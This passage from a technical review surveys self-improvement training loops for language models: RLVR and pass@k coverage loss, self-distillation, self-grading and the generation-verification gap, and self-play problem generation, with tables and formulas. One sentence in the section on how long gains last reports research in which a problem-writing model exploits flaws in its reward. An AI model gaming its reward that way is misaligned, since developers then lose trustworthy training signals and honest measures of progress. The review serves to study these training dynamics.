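A retained share of 469% means that most of the gain on the first task didn't come from training the rephrasing step into the model. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%, so practice and filtering account for much of the improvement. When they trained it on the rephrased answers without the filter, it reached 87.5%.

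The method also worked for judgments. The model learned to ignore biased hints in a question without first rewriting the question to remove them. It also learned to choose the better of two chatbot answers in four tokens. The original procedure listed criteria and scored each one separately, which took five to six times the computation of an ordinary judgment. The trained model agreed with human raters more often than the original procedure did.

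A model trained on only the final answers from its own step-by-step arithmetic did poorly on new problems. Yu and colleagues had the model reason through each GSM8K training problem ten times and took the majority answer, which gave 7,461 questions paired with answers but no steps. About 43% of the answers were wrong, which likely contributed to the poor results, but the missing steps are probably the larger problem. Solving word problems, unlike rephrasing a question or ignoring a hint, takes long chains of dependent steps, which in theory are hard to compress.

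Yu and colleagues point to work by other researchers who removed the reasoning steps gradually during training. This worked much better than removing them all at once, but the trained model still did worse than one that writes out its steps. A newer or larger model can presumably do more arithmetic without writing out steps than Llama 2 could, but the experiment is still a reason not to assume that every gain from longer reasoning can become a gain in direct answers.

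A milder kind of compression happens in ordinary training. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, three rounds of ReST-EM cut the average answer length from 1,536 tokens to 1,114 while accuracy rose. HSIR, which selects against repetition, cut it to 896. The models still reasoned in steps but took fewer unnecessary ones.

### Losses outside the training task

A model can improve on the problems it practises and get worse at others. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with IRPO, which pairs a right attempt with a wrong one and trains the model to prefer the right one. They did the same with HSIR's selection of attempts, and tested both models on MedQA as well:

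| Method | Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | GSM8K | 91.4% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| IRPO | MedQA | 52.6% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| HSIR with paired attempts | GSM8K | 91.4% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| HSIR with paired attempts | MedQA | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.5% |

After the first round, the model trained with IRPO gained about half a point in maths and lost 11 points in medicine. A developer who checked only the maths scores would have seen what looked like a harmless plateau. IRPO keeps training the model from the previous round instead of restarting from the base model as ReST-EM does, so side effects can build up.

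The model may still have its medical knowledge, since some of the decline could come from answers in the wrong format. GSM8K answers are numbers and MedQA answers are letters, and the researchers counted any response without a readable answer as wrong. HSIR's results show that repeated training doesn't have to cause such losses, at least over three rounds.

The researchers also trained on MedQA and tested on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. IRPO's score fell from 23.7% to 22.5%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the drop means little. HSIR's score rose from 28.8% to 34.6%, which suggests that it taught the model something more generally useful.

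### The best model may be a poor starting point

As with sharpening, if a round of training produces a model that nearly always gives the same answer, the next search has little to find. In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) measured this effect in a model that answers factual questions by querying a collection of Wikipedia passages. The model receives a reward if its final answer matches the answer key.

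Search-E1 alternates between two kinds of training. In the first, the model makes five attempts at each question, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more probable. In the second, a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. The teacher is no more capable than the student, but it has the list of queries from an efficient successful attempt, while the student works without it. Training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

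A 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 41.5% after the first stage of reinforcement learning to 44.0% after three cycles of reinforcement learning and self-distillation. The first self-distillation stage added 0.6 points and the last added 0.3. Reinforcement learning alone reached 42.6% over three rounds. When Liang and colleagues ran it for as many training steps as the full method, accuracy peaked at 42.7% and then declined. Doing all the reinforcement learning first and distilling once at the end gave 43.2%.

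Keeping the attempts up to date also mattered, since accuracy reached only 43.0% when every round reused successful attempts from the first. Liang and colleagues also dropped questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts, because these no longer provide a training signal. Without this step, accuracy was 43.2%. Like HSIR, Search-E1 does better when it spends less of its training on problems the model has already mastered.

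Liang and colleagues tested how far each distillation stage should go by saving several versions of the model during the second distillation stage and starting the next stage of reinforcement learning from each. They also measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it strongly favours one.

As distillation continued, accuracy on validation questions rose from 42.9% to 43.8%, while entropy fell to 0.69 of its starting value. In a choice between two equally likely words, the same drop would make one word a little more than four times as likely as the other. Reinforcement learning, the next stage, reached 43.7% when it started from an earlier version that had kept 0.86 of its entropy, but only 43.2% when it started from the final, most accurate version. The final version also produced fewer distinct attempts for reinforcement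 learning to learn from.

A difference of half a point on a single model is small, but the full three-cycle run showed a difference in the same direction. When Liang and colleagues always continued from the most accurate version, the final result was 43.4% instead of 44.0%. They therefore choose the most accurate version among those that have kept at least 85% of their entropy. Picking the strongest model at the end of each round, as AlphaGo Zero did with its 55% rule, is thus not always the best approach for a language model. AlphaGo Zero could rely on search and added noise to keep its games varied.

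Self-distillation can also make a model worse. When the teacher saw the complete successful attempt, including the retrieved passages and the answer, the student scored 42.0%, lower than with no distillation. A teacher that already has the answer doesn't need to search, so the student learned to search less, even though it didn't have the answer. Its average number of queries fell from 2.12 to 1.38 per question. Training can improve how a student finds facts, but it can't enable the student to reproduce facts that only its teacher has seen.

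### Several rounds in pretraining

Most writing has no answer key. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop on ordinary web pages about mathematics. Writers leave out much of the thinking behind a passage, so the model tries to write down the missing background and reasoning. The next model trains on the text with these "latent thoughts" added, and then writes better ones.

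The human text itself replaces the answer key. For each passage, the model writes four possible thoughts and picks one at random, with chances proportional to

weight = p(thought) × p(passage | thought) / q(thought | passage)

The first factor is how likely the thought was before the passage appeared, and the second is how well it predicts the passage. The denominator is how likely the model is to write the thought when given the passage. With invented values, a thought that merely gives away the next sentence might have a weight of 0.0001 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.0003, while one that supplies a step of the derivation might have a weight of 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.02. The model is then about 67 times as likely to pick the second thought. The method checks whether a thought helps to explain what the author wrote, but not whether it is true.

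Ruan and colleagues first trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a small set of thoughts from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. They then ran four rounds on the same 1.9 billion tokens of text, retraining from the original model each time so that only the quality of the thoughts could change between rounds. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose for three rounds and levelled off in the fourth. With extra training on MATH problems, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round. The trained models also beat a model given the same amount of training on the raw text.

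A second experiment shows more directly that the rounds built on each other. The model read new text in each round, and Ruan and colleagues compared the latest model's thoughts with those of a frozen earlier version. The latest model's thoughts led to better results, and its lead grew in later rounds. Longer search also helped. Choosing among eight thoughts worked better than choosing among four, two or one.

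The training had a side effect here too. When the models solved GSM8K problems after seeing a few worked examples, their accuracy fell from round to round, although it stayed above that of models trained on raw text. The decline disappeared after extra training on GSM8K, so the models had probably not lost the underlying skill. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text made the models worse at understanding everyday language. The models' predictions of general web text did tend to get worse over the same period.

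In preliminary experiments at a smaller scale, accuracy on problems with a few worked examples levelled off after only two rounds. Ruan and colleagues speculate that larger models might improve for more rounds before levelling off, but they tested no model with more than 1.1 billion parameters.

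## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

When researchers have run these loops on language models for several rounds, most have gained less with each round. This may be because training makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less for the next search to find. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mainly by studying RLVR. The next round can build on RLVR's gains if it teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. But if RLVR only makes the model more likely to give answers it already gave occasionally, each round uses up some of the variety that the next one needs.

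### What RLVR reinforces

In a typical setup, the model writes a group of eight answers to a problem, and an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then computes for each answer

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

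Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group contains both right and wrong answers. For a success rate p and a group of eight, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8

If a model attempts a problem eight times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is over 99% if it solves the problem half of the time, 8% if it solves it once in 100 attempts, and 0.8% if it solves it once in 1,000. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) therefore gets very little signal from the problems that a model most needs to learn to solve.

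### How pass@k can fall while accuracy rises

For a single problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the pass@k of a test set is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers per problem, count the c right ones, and compute the chance that k answers picked from the n include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

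Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can move in the opposite direction from pass@256. Here is an invented example with three problems:

| Problem | Success rate before training | Pass@256 before | Success rate after training | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| B | 5% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 92% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Average | 12% | 97% | 50% | 74% |

The model is now much better for someone who wants a single answer. But a group of eight answers to C now includes a correct one only 0.8% of the time, down from about 8%. With a perfect verifier and 256 attempts, the advantage of search over a single answer has fallen from about 85 points to 24. Most of that drop is welcome, because the policy can now solve A and B with much less help from search. The rest is a fall in pass@256 from 97% to 74%, which is a loss for the next round.

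### Starting models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models that other groups had trained with RLVR to the models those groups had started from. Most had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

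They also ran RLVR themselves, which shows when the losses occur. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Yue and colleagues also tried five other training algorithms, and three of them produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model.

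Before training, 256 attempts with a perfect verifier would have added 59 points to the policy's accuracy on new problems. After 450 steps, the policy had gained 18 of those points, or 31%. On the training problems, the share was 57%.

The models trained with reinforcement learning solved few problems that their starting models did not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 at least once, and all 19 were among the 23 that its starting model solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved 23. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its starting model at every number of attempts. A stronger teacher can supply reasoning that the student would almost never try.

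AlphaGo Zero began with random play and had no such ceiling. Yue and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the number of possible answers. Language allows so many that a model without pretraining would never produce an answer that earns a reward. But pretraining also limits what the model learns afterwards, because answers that depart from its pretrained habits are usually nonsense and fail the check. Sampling more randomly from the trained models didn't close the gap, even when their entropy matched the starting model's.

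### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries 23% of the time, and within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. A starting model's answers vary more than a trained model's, so lucky guesses could help it catch up when the number of tries, k, is large.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves still crossed when the researchers removed 12 AIME problems that looked easy to guess. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although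 it may well inflate the AIME scores.

The choice of k in pass@k is a bigger problem. With enough attempts, any model that gives every answer some probability will solve every problem. At 256 attempts, pass@k hardly distinguishes a problem the model solves 2% of the time from one it always solves. For the self-improvement loop, the most important k is the number of attempts the next round will make.

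The original model can overtake the trained one within a few attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on 500 problems from MATH. The trained model beat the original by 13 points with one attempt per problem and by less than 1 point with four, but trailed it by 1.6 points with eight. If each round of training sampled eight answers per problem, the second round would therefore find a right answer to slightly fewer of these problems than the first.

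Yuan and colleagues used a looser scoring rule that accepted a response if any of the answers it marked as final was right, and the starting model's scores rose on every test. They conclude that some of RLVR's early gains come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

### Which problems a model loses

Yuan and colleagues think the losses come from practising problems the model can already solve, which they call overtraining. If one answer in eight is right and that matches the true success rate, pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise it, but keeps shifting probability towards the solutions the model samples most.

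The argument is slightly too strong, because a single success may be a fluke. If the model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, 4% of groups will contain a success, but the problem's pass@256 is only 72%. For most problems with an observed success, the model is much less likely to fail all 256 attempts.

Their training run fits the account. They trained the model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Problems it answered correctly at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% of the training to 64% by the end. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

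Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that the losses occur on problems that the starting model rarely solves, roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time. GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by an average of 39 points, but by less than a point on the main test set. According to Zhou, a group of eight attempts misses a solution with a 1% success rate 92% of the time, and training on other problems changes the same weights, so the rare solution may disappear before any group contains it.

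The explanation is plausible, but Zhou's data don't independently confirm those of Yue and colleagues. Zhou's starting model and first training run have exactly the same pass@1 and pass@256 scores as theirs on both test sets. Yet Zhou describes a run of 1,000 updates, while Yue and colleagues reported those scores after 150 steps. Zhou also counts an average of 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 across all groups. These counts can't both be right if they cover the same problems.

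### Solutions that the model stops starting

In the Countdown task, a model has to reach a target from a few given numbers. It can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, could measure what share of them a model finds in 320 attempts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model:

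| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

After RLVR, the model could solve a wider range of problems than the untrained model, but a considerably narrower range than at step 50. The untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format, so learning the format probably explains much of the early improvement.

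Zhou and Li then gave the fully trained model the first number and operation of a solution, such as "4 ×", and let it continue. This raised the share of attempts that completed a solution with the chosen opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. In 28 cases, the model had used an opening at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given those openings, it completed 53% of its attempts, so it could still carry out many solutions that it no longer started on its own.

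Asking the model for a different method hardly helped. Blending the weights of some later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no loss of accuracy. But even with 2,048 attempts, the model at step 275 did not solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50.

Zhou and Li found similar narrowing on six sets of maths problems. RLVR raised pass@1 by 13 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 17 in a 14-billion one, while pass@64 barely changed. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger. Entropy fell much less in OLMo-3, an open model trained on worked solutions and on preferences between answers before RLVR. RLVR raised its pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, so higher accuracy doesn't have to mean less variety.

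Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, took 13 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved during RLVR, and planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions to GSM8K problems. Simple classifiers could detect the mistakes from the model's internal state equally well in every version. The internal state at the final answer did change, enough for a classifier to tell early versions from late ones.

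They conclude that RLVR changes which answers the model gives but not its reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. The earliest version had already received 200 steps of RLVR, and later training added only 3.3 points to pass@1, so there was little improvement for the classifiers to detect. Recognising a planted mistake is also a different skill from finding a solution. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% in this model, a difference of only three problems out of 128.

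### How unsolved problems become solvable

A model may fail at a long problem even though it can do every step. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. At 80%, it would need about 70,000 attempts on average to succeed once, so 256 attempts would almost always produce no correct solution. This assumes that steps fail independently and that the model never catches its own mistakes.

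Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether practice on single steps has this effect. They invented four systems of symbols, such as a simplified Enigma machine, each with its own rules for combining elements. They trained small models from three families on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%.

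RLVR can therefore teach a model to solve new problems without showing it solutions to them. The chains were short, though, and rewards started near zero, so the models may also have been learning unfamiliar rules and notation. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

Yuan and colleagues got a similar result by training only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts. GRPO ignores such problems, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. Training then makes those answers less probable and others, including some right ones, more probable. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder tests. Training on problems with more successes could lower pass@256.

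Their full method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, and it mainly prevents losses. On two of the harder test sets, pass@256 was 78.5% and 80.9% before training and 78.5% and 81.1% after, whereas an ordinary method lost 8 to 10 points. The full method gained 10 points on AIME 2025, or three problems out of 30.

The length of training may also matter. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, as finding that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. Both Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues found the opposite when they simply continued their runs, so any benefit presumably depends on the controls as well as the length.

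In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from an outside teacher, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, but they failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

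The study doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from the teacher's solutions alone. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problem on its first attempt. Many answers may have been cut off or misread, in which case some of the improvement came from fixing that.

### Where the findings conflict

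Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if the model fails it 128 times in a row, so turning a 0.2% chance of success into reliable success counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues would say that the model could already solve the problem. In both accounts, RLVR builds on things the model can already do.

Results conflict on whether ordinary RLVR lowers pass@256. Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtook trained ones on every benchmark. Cai and colleagues found effects ranging from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 18. Some of that spread is noise, since AIME has only 30 problems, but the 18-point loss was on 500 problems from MATH. Differences in training length and in how well the starting model formats its answers could explain much of the rest.

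The proposed remedies conflict too. Yuan and colleagues concentrate training on problems with no observed success. Zhou trains normally on problems that the starting model solves at least once in eight attempts, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the others. Both report better pass@256 than ordinary RLVR. Both methods may work by limiting the damage that ordinary updates do, but nobody has compared them in the same setup.

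All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs covered a single type of problem. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the gains from much larger and more varied training runs.

### Lost variety as a cause of plateaus

Researchers call the loss of variety in a model's answers *diversity collapse*. The Search-E1 experiments gave direct evidence that it can limit self-improvement, because a slightly less accurate model with more varied answers led to a better next round.

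But lost variety can't be the only cause. In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on new problems rose only 1.2 points in the last 150 steps, although pass@256 was still 36 points higher, which means that repeated sampling still solved many more problems than a single attempt. The policy gained another 9 points on the training problems over the same steps. Training was increasingly teaching the model about those particular problems, which lowers the retained share on new ones.

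Developers can recover some variety by searching with more than one version of a model. When Zhou and Li split 64 attempts evenly between the step-50 and step-275 versions of their Countdown model, the share of solutions found rose from 11% to 21%. Average accuracy per attempt fell from 28% to 16%, but a search for training data can discard the wrong answers.

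## Loops in which the model judges itself or sets its own problems

Almost every loop so far relied on something outside the model to judge its answers, such as the rules of a game, an answer key or a computer that runs programs. Most questions people care about have no such check. For those, developers can have the model grade its own answers. They can also have it write the questions, which gives it an unlimited supply of practice. But a model tends to overlook its own mistakes, and the mistakes it overlooks become training data.

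### Checking compared with answering

Self-grading helps only if a model is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation-verification gap*:

gap = accuracy of the answers after filtering − accuracy before filtering

A verifier scores each answer, and a filter discards low-scoring answers or gives them less weight. If the model that wrote the answers also scores them, the gap is the search advantage the model gets from sampling many answers and grading them itself.

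Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. When it grades its answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 69%, a gap of 9 points. If it accepted 90% of both kinds, the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues also compute a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement.

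Researchers drew 128 answers per question from models with up to 72 billion parameters. The weakest models solved some school maths problems, but almost no form of self-grading helped them. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

Song and colleagues also had one model verify another's answers. The gap grew when the verifier was stronger and shrank when the writer was stronger, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Training a model on its own verdicts makes it a better writer, so the gap closes unless the model also becomes a better verifier.

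The gain from filtering a model's answers by its own grades depends heavily on the task. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, while the 7-billion version gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one point at every size of Qwen-2.

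However, models can recognise some facts that they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and more training usually closed the gap. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern for old share prices and basketball scores. This is consistent with the trivia result, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer for the model to judge, whereas a self-training model has to produce it. If the model never names the cure, the filter can't select it, even if the model would recognise it.

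When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, as it often does in RLVR. The researchers suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

How a developer asks the model for its verdict also matters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap disappeared after one round when the verdict was just the probability of the word "Correct". Combining grading methods helped. The largest Qwen-2 model had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three methods alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

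### Equations for a closing gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into a forecast of how far a loop will go. They track two quantities, both of which fall as the model improves. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same measure for the answer that the model selects after scoring several. The difference G = U_s − U_v drives the improvement:

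dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, and α and β set how fast the two uncertainties fall. The constants k and b describe how strongly the gap drives training and how large a gap remains when progress stops. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier. The gap then shrinks exponentially towards b/k:

G(t) = b/k + (G(0) − b/k) × e^(−k(α − β)t)

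The total improvement in the solver works out as

total fall in U_s = (G(0) − b/k) / (1 − β/α)

The ratio β/α is the verifier's improvement per unit of improvement in the solver. If the verifier doesn't improve, the solver gains only the usable part of the starting gap. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the total gain is twice as large, and at 90% of the solver's speed it is ten times as large. If both improved equally fast, the gap would never close and the equations would set no limit on the gain, but they would eventually stop applying because uncertainty can't fall below zero.

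Exponential curves fitted the uncertainties well over ten passes of self-training. This fit is modest support, because an exponential with a free starting point, speed and end point can fit most smooth sequences of shrinking gains. The exponential shape also follows from treating the driving force as a linear function of the gap. Sun and colleagues checked this approximation against their training runs but did not derive it from how networks learn.

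As with sharpening, lower uncertainty can mean that a model is more confidently wrong. But accuracy rose in these runs. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 30% to 45% on the MATH problems it trained on.

Sun and colleagues then gave the models some answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this raised a small Llama model's score by 3.4 points on MATH but lowered it by 0.8 points on GSM8K. Self-training alone had already raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 63% to 89%, close to DeepSeek-V3's 91%. Giving the models these answers early or late in training made little difference.

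### Self-grading against an answer key

Logic puzzles allow a direct comparison between self-grading and perfect grading. In Knights and Knaves, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the player has to work out who is who from their statements. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The model wrote several answers to each puzzle and graded each answer repeatedly. Training then raised the probability of answers the model had clearly accepted relative to those it had clearly rejected. The comparison runs used an answer key for grading instead.

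One self-graded round raised accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% after one round with the answer key. Two self-graded rounds reached 43.3% and three reached 44.1%. The 44.1% came from the best of several settings for grading strictness. The others gave 40.4% to 42.6%, so the third round may have added nothing.

Qi and colleagues also trained in two stages, moving on to puzzles with four or five people in the second:

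| Grading in stage one | Grading in stage two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self | No second stage | 40.7% |
| Self | Self | 44.8% |
| Self | Answer key | 53.3% |
| Answer key | No second stage | 46.6% |
| Answer key | Self | 48.0% |
| Answer key | Answer key | 53.3% |

Self-grading worked as well as the answer key in the first stage, provided the second stage used the key. When the first stage used the key, self-grading in the second stage added only 1.4 points, while the key added 6.7. Rough verdicts seem to be enough to correct a model's most obvious mistakes, but the model can't detect the mistakes that remain.

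Larger models may do better. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters criticised and rewrote its answers, then trained on pairs in which rewriting had turned a rejected answer into an accepted one. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% in runs that used the answer key. Those runs included no rewriting, so the comparison somewhat favours self-grading. The same procedure did not improve the 1-billion-parameter model, which often changed right answers into wrong ones.

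Self-grading mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, since pass@1 rose and pass@32 barely changed. It worked less well outside logic puzzles. After training on a broad set of reasoning questions, many without checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter model improved only from 75.8% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems.

### Problems that the model writes

A model learns less and less from a fixed set of problems as it masters them. In Go, self-play avoids this because the opponent improves along with the player. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) seeks an equivalent in programming. One language model alternates between proposing problems and solving them. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two.

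The solver gets a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds

The proposer therefore gets the most reward when the solver rarely succeeds, but none when every attempt fails. If the solver makes eight attempts and its true success rate is p, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is highest when p is about 26%.

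Absolute Zero uses no human-written problems, but it has an outside verifier, because the computer determines the right answer. Its gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Practice on programs also improved the models' maths.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the outside verifier. A Challenger model writes maths problems and gets the highest reward when a Solver model is most uncertain, meaning that its answers disagree. The Solver's most common answer then serves as the answer key. Three rounds of training raised maths scores by 6.5 points.

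The Challenger's reward favours the problems on which the Solver's majority vote is least reliable, yet the Solver trains on that vote. Suppose the Solver gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority of nine votes is then wrong 73% of the time, and training on a wrong majority makes the wrong answer more probable. The vote is more reliable when the wrong answers differ from one another.

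### How long the gains last

Most of the improvement from self-set problems comes early, even with an outside verifier. *SQL-Zero* (2026) trains models to write database queries and checks the queries by running them. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 6.6 points, 5.1 of them in the first round, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points, 6.3 of them in the first round.

Training can also make the model worse. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play often collapses after early gains, and attributes this to problems that look different but exercise the same skills. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that traces the plateau in long runs to a problem-writing model that exploits flaws in its reward. In Absolute Zero, the problems get harder over time, but *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that the entropy of the model's answers still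 collapses, as it does in RLVR. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), calls collapse the default outcome unless developers control which problems enter the training set and tie the reward to something real.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, tested whether more computation would help. They gave several methods 11 physics textbooks to learn from and tested Qwen3-8B on difficult exercises that they had removed from the books. For five of the methods, they measured progress during the run. The scores show the share of question parts solved within eight attempts, which was 29.4% before training:

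| Method | Source of improvement | Reported score | Progress during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonito | Questions and answers generated from textbook passages | 28.1% | Never clearly improved |
| Intuitor | Reward for the model's own confidence | 38.2% | Peaked, then declined |
| R-Zero | Self-set problems and majority votes | 39.1% | Peaked, then declined |
| ACE | Notes compiled from solved problems | 41.9% | Rose quickly, then flat |
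| GEPA | Instructions refined on solved problems | 44.3% | Rose, then flat |

Bonito took 8 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and R-Zero took 614. ACE was at about 40% after 8.5 GPU-hours, and another 54 brought no further improvement. The 76-fold range is limited evidence of what more compute would do, because it compares different methods and nobody ran any one of them with 76 times its usual budget.

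Self-judging can't explain all five plateaus, because ACE and GEPA used the textbook answers. These two methods change the text the model reads before each question, not its weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the textbook answers scored 38.8%, about the same as R-Zero and Intuitor. But on Knights and Knaves, using the answer key gave a clear advantage, so how much outside verdicts help depends on the task.

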